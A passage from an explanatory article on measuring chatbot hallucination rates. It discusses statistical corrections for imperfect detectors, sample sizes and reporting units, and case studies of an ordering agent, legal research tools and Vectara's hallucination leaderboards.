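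| PPI | 11.0% | ± 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 10.4% | ± 3.5 points |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels. The 10,000 detector verdicts are worth about as much as 90 more human-checked answers.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the detector is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. In tests on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons for each of three pairs of models, with human labels for only a tenth of them, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The gap would be smaller with a good hallucination detector, because the judges in this test were poor. In half the cases, their sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14, where guessing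 gives 1.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels are old. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with one that hallucinates in 2% of answers, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.90. The measured rate is now 11.4%. PPI still subtracts the 7 points estimated from the old chatbot's answers and gives 4.4%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. So PPI++ is the better choice for a developer who can label a random sample of the answers being measured. Rogan-Gladen is better for one who has only earlier labels and good reason to think that the detector's error rates haven't changed.

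### Error rates often don't carry over

That last condition is hard to meet. For the reasons given earlier, FaithJudge's sensitivity of 0.81 and specificity of 0.87 are not suitable for correcting the measured rate of a real support chatbot.

A detector's accuracy can vary from one set of answers to another, even on the same kind of task. In Ravikumar's study, the LLM judge disagreed with the human annotator on 2.3% of films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys, which have long, obscure titles that are hard to match. A correction based on the films would have been badly wrong for the toys. The choice of detector mattered even more. On the same human-checked toy recommendations, a widely used text-matching rule gave a hallucination rate of about 6%, while the annotator found a rate of about half.

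*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found that the wording of a prompt alone may change a detector's error rates. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made claims about them. The scorer had an F1 of 0.92 overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. Some of this range may be due to chance, because there were only 48 answers per prompt. The reference labels also came from another LLM. On a separate sample with many difficult answers, the scorer's F1 was only 0.67.

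Differences like these can distort comparisons, such as a test of whether a new prompt makes a chatbot hallucinate more. In one of Crayton's comparisons, a prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points by the scorer's labels. The reference labels for the same answers showed a rise of 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected each rate separately. This shrank the scorer's 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the corrected rates couldn't establish whether the choice of prompt had any effect.

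The safest approach is to estimate the detector's error rates on a random sample of the same answers whose rate is being measured. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest by sending part of each day's sample to human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lacks such a sample, so it corrects an AI judge's comparisons of pairs of human peer reviews using error rates measured on AI-written reviews. It describes the assumption that these rates also hold for human reviews as plausible but untested.

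### Grading with the detector that did the filtering

Suppose a company withholds every answer that its detector flags, then runs the same detector on the answers it showed. If the detector always gives the same result on the same text, the measured rate is 0%, because every answer shown has already passed. But in the earlier example, 19 of the 802 answers shown are hallucinated, so the residual rate is 2.4%.

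The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the 2.4%. With the original sensitivity and specificity, it turns 0% into −19%. Those values no longer apply, because the detector flags none of the remaining answers. Its sensitivity on them is therefore 0 and its specificity is 1, which makes the formula 0/0. The company would measure 0% whether the residual rate were 0.1% or 40%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) makes the same point about a working chatbot that takes orders, discussed in the next section.

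An LLM judge whose verdicts vary from run to run would flag a few of the answers on the second pass, but the measured rate would still be misleading. As earlier sections showed, best-of-N selection and rewriting cause a milder form of the same problem. In Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study, for example, the checker flagged nothing in 96% to 99% of the final answers, although some of the claims it accepted were wrong.

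*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) recommends checking repairs with an instrument outside the loop. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), an AI judge accepted or rejected machine-written exam questions, and an independent judge then did the same. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that its headline rate depends on the judge and isn't a measured defect rate.

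An independent detector is better, but its published sensitivity may overstate how many errors it catches in answers that have already passed a filter, because detectors often miss the same errors. Masimov and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Their second checker, GPT-5.4, confirmed 82% of the hallucinations that the first checker caught, but flagged only about a third of the errors that the first missed (after adjusting for how the researchers chose claims for the doctor to review). The doctor's review found only five errors, too few for a precise figure, but a drop is plausible, especially since both checkers used the same retrieved passages.

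Suppose the second detector has a published sensitivity of 0.81 and specificity of 0.87, but catches only 30% of the 19 hallucinations the first one missed. If its specificity stays the same, it flags 13.4% of the 802 answers. The correction then gives a residual rate of 0.6%, a quarter of the true value.

A new prompt for the same underlying model may not make a judge independent enough. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares five ways of judging whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone. With GPT-5-mini as the model, at least four of the five methods were wrong on each of 48 tasks, mostly because they rejected successful attempts. With a Qwen model, this happened on 78 tasks, and in 71 of those the methods accepted failed attempts.

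The most reliable way to measure the residual rate is to have people check a random sample of the answers users saw.

### How many answers people need to check

If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be above zero. The largest rate r that is reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − r)^1,000 = 0.05,

which gives r = 0.3%. With a higher rate, the chance of finding nothing would be below 5%. A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so a company that wants to show that its rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations.

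A small test can make a chatbot look perfect. If the true rate is 2.4%, a test of 100 answers has a 9% chance of finding no hallucinations. A claim of "98% hallucination-free" means little without the sample size. Two hallucinations in 100 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, while 20 in 1,000 narrow the range to 1.2% to 3.1%.

These calculations assume that the reviewers catch every hallucination. If they catch 80%, finding none in 1,000 answers shows only that the rate is below about 0.4%. The calculations also assume that the answers are independent. If the 1,000 answers come from 50 documents, and the chatbot either always or never misreads a given document, the sample contains only 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper limit is about 6%. One way to estimate the margin of error in such cases is to resample whole documents or conversations instead of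 single answers.

### Rates per claim, per answer and per conversation

A residual rate of 2.4% per answer can look very different in other units. If each answer contains five claims and the errors are independent, about 0.5% of claims are hallucinated. A user who reads 20 independent answers has a

1 − 0.976^20 = 38%

chance of seeing at least one hallucination. A company could therefore describe the same chatbot as 99.5% accurate, 97.6% accurate or wrong in 38% of long conversations.

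The conversion from a per-answer rate to a per-conversation rate depends on how errors cluster. Only 2.4% of conversations are affected if the errors all occur in a few conversations where the search step fetched the wrong document and every answer is hallucinated, but 48% are affected if no conversation contains more than one error. The actual share can only be found by counting the affected conversations.

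In Masimov and colleagues' study, the error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. They estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, and each answer had about seven accepted claims. If those errors were independent, about a fifth of the answers would contain at least one. Their wide interval for claims, 0.7% to 6.7%, corresponds to between 5% and 40% of answers. Even 5% is well above their headline figure of 1.7% of final answers.

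Sensitivity and specificity must be measured on the same unit as the rate, either claims or whole answers. In the first section's example, a detector that passes 95% of faithful claims flags about 40% of faithful ten-claim answers. Putting this 40% into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the claim-level specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.81 would give a chatbot that never hallucinated a corrected rate of 46%.

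The rate also depends on the denominator. The 19 hallucinated answers in the example are 2.4% of the 802 answers shown but 1.9% of the 1,000 questions asked. A company could lower the second figure by having its chatbot refuse more questions.

### What a report of a hallucination rate should state

Crayton gives a list of what to record when an automatic scorer produces a result, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) has a shorter one for LLM judges, which includes keeping at least one measure that needs no judge. For a chatbot's hallucination rate, readers need to know:

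- what counted as a hallucination, including how reviewers treated true additions that the source doesn't support
- whether the rate is per claim, answer or conversation, and whether the total includes withheld answers and refusals
- how the company chose the answers, and which versions of the chatbot and detector it used
- whether the detector that measured the rate also filtered, selected or rewrote the answers
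- how many hallucinated and faithful answers the detector flagged and passed in a human-checked sample, since accuracy or F1 alone isn't enough for a correction
- the measured rate, any corrected rate, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-checked sample

A company that checks its answers by hand can report most of this in a few sentences, for example: "In November, customers asked our chatbot 10,000 questions, and it answered 8,020. Reviewers compared a random sample of 1,000 of those answers with their sources. They found at least one unsupported claim in 24 answers, or 2.4% (95% interval: 1.6% to 3.5%). We counted unsupported claims even if they were true. Our detector had already filtered these answers, and we didn't use it to calculate this rate."

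## What measurements of working systems show

A measurement of a finished product covers everything that can go wrong in it, including a search step that fetches the wrong document or a program that fails to act on its detector's warnings. People who checked an ordering agent by hand found far more errors than its automatic checks had flagged. People who checked three legal research tools by hand found far more errors than the tools' makers had led customers to expect. Automatic leaderboards don't need human checkers, but their hallucination rates depend heavily on the choice of test.

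### An ordering agent that passed every conversation

In *Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied an agent, a chatbot that can also take actions, for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products and places the order once the customer confirms. It is a deployed product, but a program generated the study's conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation. Half were for English speakers and half for Mandarin speakers, and most had five to nine customer messages.

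An LLM judge gave each conversation three pass-or-fail scores, for whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its replies. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate quality gate, which did not use the judge's scores or notes, failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

An analyst also read the transcripts in full, including the agent's calls to its tools:

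| Conversations | Problems found by reading | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|
| First 31 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 |
| All 100 | 23 separate defects | 0 |

The "one in five" in the title is rough. Two out of nine is 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%, and a looser estimate pooled over several batches is 18%. The result for all 100 conversations is clearer, since the gate passed every one, although the count of 23 defects relies on a single analyst's reading.

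The two rows also seem to measure different things. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations, which include the first 31, so it can't have caught the two patterns in the first row, although the paper credits it with them. They probably came from the judge, whose failing scores the system saves as test cases. If so, the judge caught about a fifth of the patterns and the gate caught none.

The judge's notes support this explanation. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for such problems, so it marked 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice. None of the notes affected the gate, which passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response.

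In one scenario, the customer asks what is in her cart, mentions that she has just realized she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent has to check the items in the cart for dairy, but the judge classified the problem as one of brand voice.

A few kinds of defects in the study are hallucinations, though most of the defects are not. The agent made up a statistic about the share of orders, quoted wrong totals, and said items were in the cart when they weren't. The correct totals and cart contents are in the output of the agent's tools, so a detector that sees only the conversation can't check those claims. The judge was moderately good at catching the invented statistic and poor at catching wrong totals and false claims about the cart.

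Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the missing categories and letting its verdicts fail a conversation. This might catch many more defects, but nobody measured how many of the judge's notes were right. Two annotators who couldn't see the judge's output read 80 conversations. One flagged defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. Of the 8 that only one of them flagged, 7 had a real defect. So at least 15 of the 80 conversations (19%) had a defect, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220. If the two sets of conversations are similar, many of the notes were false alarms, and failing every conversation with a note would fail many good ones.

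### What a rate of 0% can tell a company

The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations, so a company that looked only at its verdicts would have reported a failure rate of 0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this number puts no limit on the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help when there are no flags, as the last section explained.

The argument is right for this gate, which can't react to a quality problem unless the problem also breaks a fixed rule, but it doesn't hold for every detector that reports zero. Suppose a developer knows from a human-checked sample of similar conversations that a detector catches 20% of bad ones. If 15% of conversations were bad, the detector would flag at least one in a sample of 100 about 95% of the time, so zero flags would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 15%. That limit isn't very useful, but it would get lower if more conversations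 were checked and none were flagged. If the detector couldn't catch any bad conversations, zero flags would provide no evidence about the true rate, however many conversations were checked.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the true failure rate for a gate with a low but nonzero sensitivity. If the gate failed 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, assuming a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. They offer this only as an illustration, because the sensitivity is a share of recurring patterns rather than of conversations, and they assumed the specificity. The undercount would probably be smaller with real customers, because the generated conversations contained more of the problems that develop over several messages than ordinary traffic would, and the automatic checks are worst at catching those.

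The block rate from Microsoft's month of real traffic, described earlier, has the same problem to a lesser degree, because nobody reported having people check the outputs users received.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023 and early 2024, the two largest legal research companies in the United States released chatbots that answer questions from their databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its product, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG had reduced hallucinations in its research tool "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale (2025) tested these claims by checking the answers users receive from Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law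 AI searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers.

The test had 202 questions:

- 80 general questions about legal rules, including some from bar exam practice tests
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as ones about overturned cases
- 22 questions that contain a mistake about the law
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick ones that happened to produce bad answers. They pasted each question into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person then graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with those grades 85% of the time.

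They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. A response was incomplete if the tool declined, missed the question or gave correct information without citing anything. The remaining responses were accurate. The last column shows what share of the complete responses were hallucinated, calculated from the other figures:

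| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 | nearly half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates per question. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete response to only 38% of the questions, and nearly half of those responses were wrong or cited the wrong source. Reporting only the rate per question would make Ask Practical Law AI look as reliable as Lexis+ AI.

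With 202 questions, the 95% interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 23% on Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% on Westlaw. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and both intervals are well above zero.

Those intervals don't account for the choice of questions. Lawyers may ask easier questions, or fewer that depend on a recent change in the law. But the unusual questions don't explain the result, because hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions that depended on place or date, and they stayed high for general legal research. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a mistake, although one might have expected those to be the hardest.

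Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, not counting refusals. Longer answers have more room for error. If every word had the same risk of error, the Lexis+ AI rate of 17% would be about 26% at Westlaw's length, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two products. Length doesn't excuse the errors, because a lawyer who relies on a 350-word answer has to check all of it.

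### Real citations that mislead

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that LexisNexis's claim is true in a narrow sense, because the links in its answers did lead to real legal documents. But a linked document could still be the wrong one. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it gave a real case that another judge had decided.

Thomson Reuters also used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for responses that sound plausible but are completely false. By the narrower definition, a tool could get the law wrong in every answer and still have a hallucination rate of zero, as long as every case, statute and regulation it cited existed.

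The study's definition of hallucination also differs from unfaithfulness. It counts an answer that accurately repeats an outdated source as hallucinated, because the statement is false. It doesn't count a correct statement with no citation as hallucinated, even if nothing in the retrieved documents supports it. So the 17% and 33% rates could be higher or lower than the share of unfaithful answers.

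A faithfulness detector would have a good chance of catching some of the errors if it compared the tool's claims with the text of the relevant case or rules. Westlaw's tool said the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the loan money has been returned. The Court held the opposite. The tool also described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

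Other errors would be harder for such a detector to catch. Lexis+ AI wrote that Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion in that case describes such a law but then strikes it down. Many detectors score a claim by its best-supporting passage, and an entailment classifier would probably rate the passage describing the law as strong support. To flag the answer, the detector would have to connect the claim with the ruling elsewhere in the opinion.

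Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion law when it applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that describes the *Casey* standard and has not itself been overturned. Even a detector that read the whole cited case might find the answer well supported, because the Court abandoned the standard in a different case.

The study doesn't measure how much the companies' own checks help. LexisNexis mentions at least five "checkpoints" for every prompt and Thomson Reuters mentions "checks and balances", but neither has published much technical detail, so it isn't clear whether a hallucination detector is among these checks. The 17% and 33% are the hallucination rates after whatever checks the products ran.

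A comparison with an ordinary chatbot cannot separate out that effect either. The chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) shows that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions. But GPT-4 had no documents to work from, and it was instructed to avoid hedging and to cite cases, which may have led it to answer when it would otherwise have declined. The gap between 43% and 17% therefore combines the effects of retrieval, any later checks and different instructions.

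### The companies' response and later tests

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because the researchers had no access to it. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters agreed to provide access shortly after that version came out. The retest produced the 33% rate, the highest among the three products.

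All of these results are now more than two years old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for that reason. It notes that LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025 and that Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel for Westlaw in August 2025. The Stanford rates aren't evidence of how often either assistant hallucinates.

In October 2025, the research company Vals AI tested a different set of legal research tools. It compared three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and human lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI systems matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy. That is an improvement on what the Stanford team had found a year and a half earlier, although the questions and grading were different, and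 a comparison with lawyers doesn't give a hallucination rate. An earlier Vals AI report had covered a Thomson Reuters product, also called CoCounsel, but it tested tasks such as summarizing and answering questions about documents rather than legal research. Vaquill lists Westlaw as having declined to take part in a 2025 Vals AI benchmark and LexisNexis as having withdrawn, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a competitor's marketing page.

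The newer Westlaw product has one documented failure. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A single brief can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have prepared with the tool without errors.

### Vectara's leaderboard before and after November 2025

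Legal experts took several months to grade answers to 202 questions by hand. Vectara's leaderboard automates this kind of grading on a much larger scale. Vectara gives each language model a set of articles to summarize, runs its own detector, HHEM, on every summary, and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Developers build chatbots from these models, but Vectara tests them without the search steps or filters that a finished chatbot would have.

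On Vectara's original 1,000-article test, the best models had hallucination rates of around 1% by April 2025, according to a saved copy of the leaderboard, Ecosyste.ms' *Leaderboard Comparing LLM Performance at Producing Hallucinations when Summarizing Short Documents*. The test could no longer separate these models well, because a measured rate of 1% on 1,000 articles has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points from chance alone. A model at 0.8% and one at 1.2% might be equally good. Vectara gave the closeness of the top scores as one reason for building a new test.

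The new test, launched in November 2025, has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are straightforward, such as a news story about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a manual that explains how an electronic device selects its startup mode. The articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. Larger models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Several of the best-known models did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

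The rates rose because Vectara had changed the articles and the instructions, not because the models had become less reliable. Vectara also reports that rates are higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rise with article length. So a model's rate depends heavily on what it has to summarize, and a rate from short news stories is a poor guide to how it will handle technical manuals.

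Part of the rise probably comes from counting whole summaries rather than individual claims. The instructions limit a summary to 20% of the original's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary with more claims. If a model gets one claim in 200 wrong and its errors are independent, 2.5% of its five-claim summaries contain an error, compared with 18% of its 40-claim summaries. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can see when one model has written more than another.

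The detector could also be responsible for some of it, because detectors tend to lose accuracy on long sources. HHEM may raise more false alarms on the new articles or miss more real errors, and the published results don't include a human check that would show which. The larger sample cuts the margin of error from sampling to about 0.7 percentage points at a rate of 10%, but it doesn't reduce HHEM's mistakes.

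HHEM's mistakes might also affect some models more than others. The models Vectara calls "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, were among those with rates above 10%, possibly because they draw more conclusions of their own from an article. Such conclusions would break the new instructions, which tell the model not to infer anything, and HHEM could flag them even where a careful reader would accept them. Vectara doesn't say how many of the flagged summaries were of this kind.

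### Refusals and the answer rate

The instructions allow a model to decline if the text is missing, unreadable or insufficient. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarized. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

Refusals can still affect the ranking under that cutoff. Suppose a model receives 100 articles, declines to summarize the five hardest, and hallucinates in three of the other 95 summaries. Its published rate is 3.2%. A model with the same abilities that never refused would have a rate of 8% if it hallucinated on all five of those articles. This is the worst case, and some refusals are correct because the article is unusable. But the top models' rates are so close that readers need both the hallucination rate and the refusal rate to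 compare them.

Neither number is automatically the right one for a company choosing a model. A company usually wants its support chatbot to decline to answer from a garbled document, but if the chatbot declines to answer from a difficult but readable one, the customer is sent to a human agent. The leaderboard counts both refusals the same way.

### A different detector gives a different ranking

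Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the LLM judge that sees human-labelled hallucinations from other answers to the same source. It covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries, as Tamber and colleagues explain. These are some of the rates in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

| Model | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
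| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

All twelve models on the poster had hallucination rates of at least 6%, while the best models on Vectara's original leaderboard had rates of around 1% in the same year. Vectara published both sets of rates, but used a different detector and a different set of tasks for each. Readers can't tell from the rates alone how much of the roughly sixfold difference between the lowest rates comes from the detector and how much from the tasks.

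The FaithJudge and new HHEM leaderboards agree on some things. A different small Gemini model comes first on each, and DeepSeek-R1 has a hallucination rate of around 10% or more on both. Most of the other models appear on only one of the two published lists, so we can't tell how well the rankings match overall.

FaithJudge's error rates on FaithBench don't carry over to other tests. It wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful summaries there, but six of the twelve models on the poster have measured hallucination rates below 13%, so it must raise fewer false alarms on this leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate is about 6%, which limits its false alarms to about that level. If nearly all of that model's flags are false alarms, its true rate is close to zero. If none are, and FaithJudge catches 81% of hallucinations as it did on FaithBench, the true rate is nearly 8%.
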